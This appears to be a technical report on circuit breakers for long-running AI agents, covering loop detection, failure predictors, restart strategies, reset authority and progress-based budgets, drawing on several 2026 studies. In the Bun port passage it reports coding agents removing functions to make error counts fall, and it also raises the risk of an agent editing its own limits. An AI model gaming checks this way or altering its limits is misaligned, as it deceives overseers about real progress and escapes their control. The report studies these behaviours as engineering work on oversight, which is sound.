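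Precog-RM's headline saving, 47.3% of computation, comes from training a model by having it attempt the same tasks many times. It ended some attempts early and used its prediction in place of the real result. The trained model then solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after full training, a gap within the variation between repetitions. A lower confidence threshold saved 63.0%, but the model then solved only 28.3%. A wrong prediction can do more harm in a deployed agent, where it can leave the user without a result, than in training, where it slightly distorts one of many attempts.

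### Runs lasting hours

Only the method that reads activations needs access to the model's internals. The others can monitor a closed model, but the evidence for all of these methods comes mostly from short or simulated tasks.

| Method | What it reads | Needs internals | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEN | The agent's own estimate | No | Puzzles, search questions, a simulated warehouse and real GitHub issues |
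| Doomed from the Start | Activations at the first six steps | Yes | Two simulated tasks of at most 20 steps, plus a smaller test in ALFWorld |
| StopLoss | The last three steps | No | Real GitHub issues, with successful runs typically taking 13 to 16 steps |
| Baidya and colleagues' monitor | The run so far | No | Conversations and two simulated environments |
| Precog-RM | The run so far and earlier runs of the same task | No | Simulated customer service, function calls and medical consultations |

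An agent that takes one step every ten seconds completes 20 steps in just over three minutes and more than 2,000 in six hours. StopLoss would check a 500-step run 166 times. Even if each check had only a one in a thousand chance of a false trip, independent of the others, StopLoss would halt about 15% of successful runs of that length. Calibrating on each run's highest score corrects for this only if the calibration runs are as long as the runs the breaker will monitor.

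Such runs are expensive to collect. Promising 99% survival requires at least 299 successful ones. If each takes 200 steps and half of all attempts succeed, the input alone costs about $6,000 at the cached prices used earlier. An operator who already keeps logs of long runs avoids most of that cost, provided no breaker halted those runs early.

The monitors also receive a smaller share of a long run. StopLoss uses only three steps, so it can't distinguish an agent that has just finished nine of ten milestones from one that has finished none. If the harness summarises the history, methods that use the entire run will receive text unlike anything in their training data. An agent may also spend an hour on a wrong approach and then recover, which a test with a 20-step limit can't show.

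Where code can check parts of the work, as with the milestones that Zhang and colleagues used, tracking progress requires only a reasonable waiting time for each part, not hundreds of earlier runs. For work without such parts, the evidence supports flagging a long run for a closer look when failure is predicted, but not yet halting it on the prediction alone.

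## What happens when the breaker trips

When a breaker trips, the harness can do anything from adding a short message to the prompt to stopping the agent for good. This choice determines how much harm a false trip does. Halting an agent three hours into good work loses those three hours, while an unnecessary warning does almost no harm. A harness with a mild response can therefore use a more sensitive trip condition, provided the response works. The table lists the main options from mildest to most severe.

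| Response | What the harness does | What a false trip costs |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Adds a message about the problem to the prompt | A distraction |
| Refuse | Returns an error instead of running the call | A step, or the task if the agent needs that call |
| Return the earlier result | Answers with the stored observation | A wrong answer if anything has changed |
| Force a different action | Rules out the repeated action and runs another | One unsuitable action |
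| Pause | Saves the run and waits for a person | A delay |
| Restart | Ends the run and starts a new one | Whatever the new run doesn't inherit |
| Halt | Ends the run | The whole result |

### Looping runs and failed runs

*DeLoop*, a study by researchers at Google and three universities, compares several of these responses on the same tasks. It defines a looping action as a call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and returns exactly the same observation. The comparison ignores spacing and argument order. A run counts as looping if it contains at least one looping action. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same position each time because it had never marked that server as visited.

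Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. The model looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, 57.3% when the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when that limit was 2,048 tokens.

To find out why, the researchers took 300 points in runs that the harness had already summarised and gave the model the history with or without its latest call and the result. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included them and in 48.8% when it didn't. But in 25.2% of the summarised runs, the model repeated a call even though it still appeared verbatim in its prompt.

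Looping runs failed more often with all six models in the comparison.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Loops may cause some of these failures, but hard tasks also take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to loop. A loop is also a poor reason to halt a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 34.3% of its 300 runs, or about 103, and about 54 of those succeeded. A breaker that halted runs at the first loop would have stopped roughly 24% of the model's approximately 228 successful runs.

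The tight token limit probably exaggerates how much summarising matters. In the earlier cost example, the first prompt alone holds 10,000 tokens, more than twice the limit in these tests, which was only 1,400 for the Gemini models. Agents that summarise at 200,000 tokens lose their records much less often, so their looping may increase less.

### Warning, refusing and halting

The researchers tested four responses on Qwen3-8B with the 4,096-token limit. The last row shows the same model after extra training, described below.

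| Response | Runs that executed a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 | 23,900 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 | 23,200 |
| Self-critique when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 | 24,100 |
| Refuse duplicates and return the earlier result | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 | 24,900 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 | 21,600 |
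| Training on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 | 12,700 |

The reminder and the self-critique barely changed anything. Refusing duplicates stopped nearly all the repeated calls from running, but the model kept proposing them. It proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the refusals. The harness still had to send the prompt and pay for each proposal, so token use rose slightly.

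Refusing a tool call limits the damage done by tools more than the cost of running the model. That is enough reason to use refusal for paid searches or customer emails. If the agent is looping on cheap file reads, the harness also needs to count refusals and respond more severely when the agent keeps proposing the same call.

Returning the earlier result can also mislead the agent. In the ten-step repair example, the agent fixed one fault before it reran the tests at step 4. If the harness returned the result stored at step 1, the agent would still see two failing tests and might undo a correct fix. Of the untrained model's repeated calls, 29.9% returned something new. The harness should therefore reuse an earlier result only when nothing that could affect it, such as the working files, has changed.

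Ending the run saved about 10% of the tokens but lowered the share of solved tasks by 3.4 percentage points. Tokens per solved task rose to about 99,500, from about 95,000 when the loops were allowed to continue. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran each response only once, and on 300 tasks, differences of two or three points can easily arise by chance.

Two other changes produced more loops and more solved tasks. One made the model's choice of words more random, which raised looping to 63.3% and success to 29.3%. The other penalised repeated words and had almost the same result. These were also single runs, but they show that an operator shouldn't judge a response only by how many loops it removes.

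### Training on the agent's own loops

The researchers' own remedy is to train the model. They collected runs on separate tasks and searched them for looping actions. Whenever the agent escaped a loop, they paired the looping action with the first later action that was different and didn't loop. In the server example, they paired the repeated search with the later call that marked the server as visited. They then used a training method called direct preference optimisation to make the second action in each pair more likely than the first, given the same history. The process doesn't require knowing whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

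After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs, down from 57.3%. It took about a third as many steps and solved about as many tasks (25.9%, compared with 25.1% before). The larger models solved more tasks than before, with Qwen3-14B rising from 45.1% to 52.3% and Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. Those gains recovered most of what the two models had lost through summarising.

Part of the change comes from finishing sooner. At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, the trained 8B model declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.6% before training. Finishing early did not lower its success rate on the 164 tasks that it answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of them, the same share as the untrained model, which took 13 steps.

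The trained model also kept just over half of its useful repeats. Looping actions fell from 24.9% to 2.5% of its steps, while repeated calls that returned something new fell from 10.6% to 5.8%.

The researchers also trained a version on loops from several environments, with less encouraging results. On AppWorld it looped less but solved 5.8% of tasks instead of 7.0%, and on ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, it solved 1.5% instead of 3.5%. The model was so weak on both that these differences mean little.

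Training doesn't replace a breaker, since about one run in 16 still looped after training. Combining the trained model with refusals lowered the share of runs that executed a loop to 1.3%. Operators who use a closed model through an API usually can't train it this way, so they have to rely on the harness.

### Forcing a different action on a screen

When a warning doesn't change what the model does, the harness can choose another action itself. Lee and Choi (2026) did this in *CANDID* for small models that operate a computer from screenshots by clicking, typing or scrolling. They first warned the model in text, describing the loop and telling it to change its approach, but it still repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time.

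Their system instead checks each proposed action against the last five. It suspects a loop if any of these rules applies:

- The action has a target on the screen, and at least two recent actions of the same type landed close to it.
- The action is a scroll or a wait, and at least two recent actions were too.
- The action types text or presses keys, and exactly the same input appears at least twice among the recent actions.
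- The model's last two responses were identical, and a recent action had the same type as the new one.
- The latest actions repeat a cycle of two to four steps. This check looks back over eight actions.

These rules would flag an agent that scrolls down a long page, so the harness adds another check. It sends the same model the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed one, and prompts it to judge whether the agent is stuck. The prompt leaves out the rule that tripped to avoid influencing the answer. If the model finds no loop, the proposed action goes ahead.

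If the model confirms the loop, the harness asks it for four alternative actions. It discards malformed ones, duplicates, any that declare the task finished and any that match the repeated pattern. If one remains, the harness runs it. If several remain, the model chooses among them. If none remain, the harness runs the original action. The harness asks for several alternatives because, according to Lee and Choi, a single new request from the same history often produces the failed action again. All four alternatives were different from one another in 47.7% of cases and identical in 8.4%.

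The system was tested on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, with five trials per setting. Some agents also had a finish check, which accepts a claim that the task is done only if four further samples all agree.

| Agent | Controls | Solved without controls, 50 steps | Solved with controls, 50 steps | Gain with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% | 34.8% | 2.0 points |
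| Qwen3-VL-30B | Loop recovery and finish check | 35.3% | 38.8% | 4.3 points |
| OpenCUA-7B | Finish check | 27.2% | 31.1% | 4.5 points |

Only the first row isolates loop recovery, and its gain of about 2 points is not much larger than the variation between trials. The finish check probably accounts for much of the gain in the second row. The check also makes agents run longer, because it keeps them from stopping. With OpenCUA-7B and a 100-step limit, the number of runs that reached the limit rose from about 19 to 65. An operator who adds a finish check therefore needs a reliable hard cap.

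In one set of runs with the 30B model, the harness confirmed a loop in 2,496 of 9,371 steps, and its loop recovery changed the action in 1,426 of those. Of the 174 tasks with at least one changed action, 26 succeeded. These tasks were probably hard to begin with, but the low success rate suggests that changing the action usually isn't enough to rescue a run. The controls added about 10% to the running time.

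Intervening more often lowered success rates. When the harness intervened after two similar actions instead of three, the 8B model solved 33.0% of tasks, almost the same as with no control. When it sampled alternatives at every step for the 30B model, success fell from 35.3% to 23.5%.

### When correction does more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that a more accurate detector isn't enough to solve this problem. They trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, the model had an AUC of 0.94, far better than the coding monitors described earlier. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps.

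The table compares success without the monitor to success with the best of the four versions tested, with and without an adjustment to the predicted probabilities. HotPotQA questions need several searches, and ALFWorld is the simulated household.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA, no monitor | HotPotQA, best version | ALFWorld, no monitor | ALFWorld, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
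| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

With MiniMax-M2.1, a monitor that was usually right cost the agent about 26 percentage points. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

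*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

which is positive only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. At those rates it should help when the model fails more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of the time, and it did help Qwen-3-8B. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of successes ruined was about 7.3 times the share of failures rescued. The model would have to fail at least 88% of the time for the intervention to help, but it failed only 36% of the HotPotQA questions.

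Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment. This is a good idea, but 50 tasks give only a rough estimate. At an 11% success rate, each pass through the pilot contains only five or six successes for estimating *d*. Some of those runs would also have failed on a second attempt without any intervention, because agents' results vary between runs. This variation inflates both *r* and *d*, so the net change is more reliable than either figure.

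Halting a run ends its chance of success, so *r* = 0 and the success rate can fall but not rise. A restart gives the agent another chance to solve the task, so *r* can be above zero.

### Restarting with the old edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines early halting with a restart. A small monitor model reads the GitHub issue and the last eight steps of a coding run, starting at step 20 of a maximum of 100. When it predicts failure, the harness ends the run and gives the same coding model a fresh attempt.

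The new run receives none of the old conversation, because the researchers noticed that a written summary tended to keep the agent following reasoning that had already failed. The harness offers the old run's code changes as an optional patch, which the agent can inspect, apply and remove. The agent is told that the earlier attempt was stopped, that its edits may be right, incomplete or wrong, and to reproduce the fault before applying them.

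Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training, running each task five times. Without a monitor, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 66.6% of the 500 runs. The researchers then set the monitor to halt up to about a quarter of successful runs, far more than most operators would accept. It halted 194 runs, of which 80 would have succeeded and 114 would have failed. The table shows what would happen to those runs under each response, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

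| Response to the 194 halts | Successes lost, of 80 | Failures rescued, of 114 | Tasks solved overall | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt only | 80 | 0 | 50.6% | −49% |
| Restart from nothing | 22 | 23 | 66.8% | +18% |
| Restart with the old edits | 7 | 33 | 71.8% | +44% |

The same monitor with the same threshold would make results much worse if it only halted runs, but it improves them if the harness restarts the runs with their earlier edits. Restarting without those edits leaves results roughly unchanged. Keeping the edits mainly helps after false trips, because a good run wrongly stopped has usually already written much of the right fix.

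The 26 additional solutions used as many tokens as about 219 ordinary runs. That is more than eight runs for each solution, compared with one and a half for an ordinary solution. The extra token use may still be worthwhile when an unsolved fault is costly, but it doesn't save money. At a stricter setting, which halts about 10% of successful runs, the model solved 69.8% of tasks using 30% more tokens.

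Two other models gained 3 to 4 points over no monitor. Their advantage over restarting from scratch was too small to be sure of for either model alone, but it was clear in the pooled results for all three. The researchers tested only one benchmark and one harness, and runs capped at 100 steps are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

Wang and colleagues also tried having Claude Sonnet 4 write corrections into the agent's prompt while it worked. The success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4% with a 9B model but fell from 66.6% to 63.4% with the 27B model. Both changes could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the idea that interrupting an agent does more harm when it was likely to succeed anyway.

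### A half-open state for agents

Nygard's half-open test, a single successful call, is too easy for a looping agent. The three states still work for agents with different rules:

- **Closed.** The agent runs, and the harness checks the trip conditions at every step.
- **Open.** The harness saves the run and refuses all its model and tool calls.
- **Half-open.** The harness changes something about the run and resumes it with a small test allowance, such as ten steps. If the agent makes measurable progress, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again.

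The change should address the reason for the trip. If the agent repeated a call that the harness had summarised, the harness can put the exact call and its result back into the prompt. The experiment with deleted records suggests this will often help. If the call and its result were already in the prompt, the harness can rule out that call for the next few steps, as in Lee and Choi's system. If a predictor expects the whole approach to fail, there is better evidence for restarting with the old edits than for resuming the run.

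Ordinary code should be able to run the progress test. For the agent that searched for "timeout" three times, the test could check whether fewer tests are failing. Ten steps without improvement don't prove that a run is hopeless, so if a run fails the progress test, pausing it for a person to review is safer than deleting the work.

The allowance also has to cover the cost of resuming. In the earlier cost example, if a pause at step 200 outlasts the five-minute cache, the first call costs about $2 and the first ten steps cost nearly $3 in total. A $1 allowance would block the first call, and the breaker would reopen without having tested anything.

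Writing a summary before the pause avoids most of this cost. Reading the history to summarise it costs about 8 cents while the cache is intact. If the summary shortens the prompt to 20,000 tokens, input for the first ten steps after the pause costs about 25 cents. But summarising can cause new loops, so the harness should keep the exact record of the calls that tripped the breaker.

A reset shouldn't clear the run's spending total. If a run has a $10 cap and every reset starts the count again, five resets allow $60 of spending. The harness should add the test allowance to the existing cap and keep the reset count outside the code that restarts the agent. Otherwise the breaker has the same fault as LiteRAG's planner, where the outer loop kept allowing new attempts.

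### Saved state and unfinished actions

To resume a run, the harness needs the conversation, the working files, the spending total, the repeat counts and a list of calls that were in progress. It should save these after every step, since a breaker may trip when the program is already failing.

An agent halted between two related edits leaves code that may not run. Wang and colleagues therefore let the old run continue after the alarm until it had made its next edit and then gone five steps without another. When they stopped it immediately, the restarted agent failed on 18.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, compared with 8.8% when they waited. Waiting makes sense after a prediction of failure but not after a spending alarm. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report, for example, would have spent over $800 for every extra minute.

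Code is unusually easy to save and restore. Vasudev and colleagues could also undo an agent's last action, because they used test environments that allow it. But a sent email cannot be undone, and a payment may be hard to reverse.

Suppose an agent requests a refund and the breaker trips before the reply arrives. The saved conversation contains a request with no result, so the model will probably request the refund again when the agent resumes. To prevent this, the harness can give each refund request a unique reference and record it before sending the request. When the agent resumes, the harness checks with the payment service whether that reference has already been processed. If the service can't confirm either way, a person should check before the agent continues.

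A restart needs the same list. If an agent has emailed 5 of 12 customers, a new run without it will email those five again. The list should also include anything that keeps costing money, such as the machines the DN42 agent rented, so the harness or the owner can decide what to delete. Automatic deletion is risky after a false trip, because the machines may hold the only copy of useful work.

### Running sub-agents

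If a harness halts only the parent agent, its sub-agents may keep spending money on results that nobody will read. The simplest way to stop them is to send every model and tool call through one shared guard, which blocks new sub-agent calls once the parent's breaker opens. Calls already in progress will finish and still cost money, so the harness should keep budget reserved for them until their actual costs are known.

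When only one sub-agent loops, the harness should stop that one and let the others continue. It can send the parent agent a short result explaining why, such as "stopped after six identical searches". The parent may then start a replacement with the same instructions, and the replacement will probably loop too. The harness therefore has to treat the replacement as another attempt at the same task and count its spending against the parent's budget.

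No experiment described here tested this arrangement. Lee and Choi say they didn't study several agents working together, and the other researchers ran one agent at a time.

### Who may reset the breaker

The agent shouldn't be able to reset its own breaker, because a model that can't recognise a loop can't reliably tell whether the loop is over. The same applies to a parent agent restarting a sub-agent. An agent that can run commands also shouldn't have access to the file or database that holds its limits, because it might change them while trying to fix the error.

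Ordinary code can safely allow one half-open test after a minor trip, such as a few repeated file reads. Vasudev and colleagues limited their monitor to three interventions per run, though they didn't test whether three was the right number. After that, or after a trip caused by spending or by an action that can't be undone, a person should decide whether the agent continues. Whoever pays the bill should decide whether to raise a dollar cap.

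The user needs enough information to tell a false trip from a real one. The error message should name the repeated call or the limit that tripped the breaker, and show the money spent, the latest progress and any unfinished external actions. Cursor reports only that it detected looping, which gives the user little information to judge by.

Pausing also depends on somebody answering. The Semafor editor was away for two weeks while his agent looped, and a question on the Mac Mini's screen would have gone unanswered for just as long. The wait would have cost him almost nothing if the harness had refused further calls until he replied. If nobody replies within a set time, the harness can end the run and keep its saved state, so a false trip delays the work without losing it.

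## Setting trip conditions that spare long tasks

A mild response reduces the harm of a false trip, but the operator still has to decide what trips the breaker. Duration and total cost are unreliable trip conditions because a successful project can run as long as a runaway one and cost more.

### Eleven days and 165,000 dollars

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes translating it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. He used about 50 Claude Code workflows, which ran up to 64 agents at once. The work cost around $165,000 at API prices, and Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms before he merged the new code.

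Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that had not yet been officially released, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code now uses the Rust version. Sumner also lists 19 features that the translation is known to have broken, all since fixed.

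The four LangChain agents in the much-repeated story ran for 11 days, as the Bun port did, and reportedly cost $47,000. The Bun port cost three and a half times as much, averaging $625 an hour, more than twice the DN42 agent's rate. Either a $40,000 cap or a one-week limit would have stopped both the LangChain agents and the Bun port.

Sumner relied on other arrangements to keep the work under control:

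- **A trial run.** The agents first translated 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections.
- **Loops with a list to empty.** One workflow worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and later ones through failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.
- **Supervision.** Sumner read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and changed the workflows when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing one another's unsaved work, so he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible.
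- **A fixed finish.** He merged the code only when every test passed, after checking that the tests had really run.

Sumner doesn't mention a spend cap. A loop that ends when a list is empty can run forever if the agents never empty it, so his own attention was probably the main protection against a runaway.

### What task-length measurements can tell an operator

Published measurements of how long a task agents can handle are a poor basis for a time limit, because they measure human working time rather than how long the agent runs. The best known come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explains that METR's 50% time horizon is the time a human needs for software tasks that the model solves half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours as the horizon at 80% success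 for Claude Mythos Preview, but that is no reason to halt this model after 4 hours. Sumner's agents did in 11 days what he thinks would have taken three engineers a year.

The measurements are also weakest for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) used, 31 take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker when a task needed judgement.

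Data from real work is more useful than benchmarks for setting limits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for serving models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark.

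High spending can also be normal. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At that company, the DN42 agent's entire $6,531 bill would not have stood out.

### Few runaways among many sound runs

The earlier example of 1,000 runs showed that most halts are false when runaways are rare, and the share of false halts grows as runaways become rarer. Suppose 1% of an operator's 10,000 runs are runaways, and the breaker halts 90% of the runaways and 2% of the sound runs. It then halts 90 runaways and 198 sound runs, so fewer than a third of its halts are correct.

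If *b* is the share of runs that are runaways, *d* the share of runaways the breaker catches and *f* the share of sound runs it halts, the share of correct halts is

*b*·*d* / (*b*·*d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

Reducing false trips helps far more than improving detection. Catching all 100 runaways would raise the share of correct halts only from 31% to 34%.

| Sound runs halted, as a share | Sound runs halted | Runaways halted | Correct halts |
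|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 90 | 31% |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| 0.5% | about 50 | 90 | 65% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

A second check can achieve the same thing. If it confirms 90% of the real runaways and clears 90% of the sound runs, the operator halts 81 runaways and about 20 sound runs. This assumes the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so it should use different evidence. A person could do the second check. At five minutes each, reviewing all 288 halts would take 24 hours for every 10,000 runs.

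The 2% figure also applies only to runs of a certain length. Suppose a breaker has a 0.1% chance of a false trip at each step, independent of the other steps. It halts 2% of sound 20-step runs, 39% of sound 500-step runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and 86% of sound 2,000-step runs. To keep the figure at 2% for 500-step runs, the chance per step has to be about 0.004%.

False trips are rarely independent. At a false-trip rate of 0.1% per step, a breaker could halt anywhere from 0.1% of 500-step runs, if the trips always hit the same few runs, to 50%, if they never hit the same run twice. Clustering lowers the number of lost runs, but it may mean that one kind of task always fails. For example, a repeat counter that doesn't exempt polling could stop every run that waits for a slow build. Operators therefore need to count false trips per run instead of per step, and separately for each kind of task.

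### When another step is worth its cost

Limits on steps and dollars are stand-ins for a question about the future, namely whether the rest of the run is worth paying for. If *p* is the chance that the run will succeed, *V* the value of success and *C* the expected cost from now on, the harness should continue while

*p*·*V* > *C*

The rule leaves out money already spent because the operator can't recover it. Ruan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff at each of their checks, where halting a run saves its remaining cost but gives up its chance of success. They avoid assigning a monetary value to success by fixing the share of runs that would succeed that the checks must let finish.

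At step 200 of the run in the earlier cost example, the next 100 steps would cost about $12 at the cached prices, including output. If a finished repair is worth $50, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of finishing within those steps is more than 12/50, or 24%. At step 100, the next 100 steps would have cost about $8, and the threshold would have been 16%. A longer run therefore needs a higher chance of finishing to justify the same number of extra steps.

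The expected cost of continuing also depends on when the harness would stop a run that isn't working. Suppose the run has a 40% chance of finishing the repair by step 300 and would otherwise continue without success to a cap at step 400. Success would cost about $12 more and failure about $28 more, so the expected cost is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 28, or about $22. The expected value is $20, so the harness should stop the run now. If the harness would instead halt an unfinished repair at step 300, continuing would cost at most $12, so it should let the run continue until then.

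The same rule applies to Sumner's project. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the work Sumner compares it with is worth $750,000, so spending $165,000 makes sense if the chance of success is above 22%. The $750,000 may be too high, because Sumner writes that Bun's team would never have done the port by hand. He also writes that he didn't at first expect the port to work, and the three-file trial gave him a better idea of the chance of success before he had spent much.

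#### Estimating the inputs

The harness has to estimate both *p* and *C*, and agents are poor at estimating *C*. Lin and colleagues asked five models to estimate a range for the remaining budget on real GitHub issues. On successful runs, the range contained the true figure in 6.5% to 44.3% of checks, depending on the model. In their simulated warehouse, extrapolating from average spending so far often predicted costs about as accurately as the models did.

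Simple extrapolation underestimates the cost of later steps when the prompt keeps growing. In the example, the first 200 steps cost about $12 including output, so extrapolation predicts about $6 for the next 100, but they cost about $12. A harness can avoid this error by applying the cost formula to the current prompt size and the approximate amount each step adds.

The operator can start with the success rate of similar tasks as an estimate of *p* and lower it as a run goes on without finishing. The predictors described earlier give more precise estimates, but researchers have tested them mostly on short runs.

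#### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule treats an unfinished run as worthless. Wang and colleagues showed otherwise when they gave a restarted agent the stopped run's edits. If the unfinished work is worth *W* whether the harness stops now or later, success adds only *V* − *W*. Further actions may also do harm, such as sending wrong emails or overloading somebody's network. With *H* as the expected harm, the rule becomes

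*p*·(*V* − *W*) > *C* + *H*

Suppose the half-finished repair in the example is worth $15 because a person could use it. Success would then add $35, so with a 40% chance of success, continuing is worth 0.4 × $35, or $14, slightly more than the $12 cost. If the agent can also change a live database and the expected harm is $3, the value of continuing falls to $11, and the harness should stop the agent.

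The rule also doesn't account for the option of restarting. A fresh run of 100 steps costs about $4, because its prompt is short. If it has a 30% chance of success, its expected gain is $15 − $4 = $11. Continuing the old run, with a 40% chance of success, has an expected gain of $20 − $12 = $8. Restarting is therefore better despite its lower chance of success, provided that a fresh run could finish in 100 steps. A deadline can reverse this result, because a restart takes time to get back to where the old run was.

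### Limits from past runs

Few operators can estimate all these quantities at each step. A simpler approach is to set a limit that nearly all successful runs of the same kind of task would have stayed within. The method for choosing a predictor's threshold also works for step and dollar limits, using each successful run's total instead of its highest score.

On SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues compared a limit based only on step count with their trained monitor, setting each to stop about 5% of successful runs.

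| Agent's model | Failed runs caught by the step limit | Failed runs caught by the monitor | Tokens saved by the step limit | Tokens saved by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 34.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.8% | 30.5% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 20.8% | 27.2% | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 16.0% |

Failed runs tend to be longer, so the step limit works better than chance. But at best it misses about two thirds of failures, and even a limit that stopped a quarter of successful runs caught only 33% to 57% of failures. These were ordinary failures in runs of at most 100 steps. Runaways would be easier to catch because they don't stop by themselves. But a limit that stops 5% of sound runs is far too strict when runaways are rare. In the 10,000-run example, it would stop 495 sound runs to catch at most 100 runaways.

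A limit intended for runaways can be much looser. Suppose the most expensive successful run in an operator's records cost $6. With 100 runaways in 10,000 runs, raising the cap from $6 to $18 costs another $12 per runaway, or $1,200 in total. If the higher cap lets another 1% of the 9,900 sound runs finish, it saves 99 runs for about $12 each. Most people who run an agent for that long would probably pay this.

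Past runs can mislead an operator who uses them to set a new limit, because the old limit cut some of them short. If the harness halts every run at 200 steps, the records contain no successful run of 300 steps, and a new limit based on them will again be too low. To avoid this, the operator can let a small random share of runs continue to a much higher cap.

Second, records go out of date. At OpenAI, the 90th percentile of researchers' daily agent use was about $11,200 in September and rose 105% by October. A daily limit set at the September level would have stopped more than a tenth of researchers a month later, some of them before they reached half their usual daily use. An operator has to recalculate limits when people start using agents for different work or when the model, price or harness changes.

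A project like the Bun port has no past runs to base limits on. A small trial can supply some of the missing data, such as a cost per file to multiply by the 1,448 files. It is less useful for predicting later stages, like fixing failing tests, which may need their own limits.

### Budgets that renew with progress

A renewable budget gives the agent a modest allowance and grants another only if a check finds progress since the previous check. The operator sets the size of the allowance, the progress check and a total ceiling. Had Sumner given his agents $20,000 at a time, they would have needed nine allowances. If they had stopped making progress on the first day, the budget would have halted them after at most two allowances, because any progress before they stalled would still have earned them the second.

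The rising cap that Zhang and colleagues tried is the closest measured test, though a weak one. The Bun port better shows what progress looks like over days, as well as several ways a simple check could go wrong.

An error count can rise because the agents did something useful. Sumner's agents exposed the 16,000 compiler errors when they reorganised code that had circular dependencies. A rule that renewed the budget only when the error count fell would have stopped them at that point. The operator has to allow for such jumps, or start a new count for each stage of the work.

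An error count can also fall without any progress. When Sumner asked for the code to compile, agents got rid of errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Before merging, he also checked that no tests had been skipped. A progress check should therefore measure something that agents can't improve by removing work, such as the number of original tests that pass.

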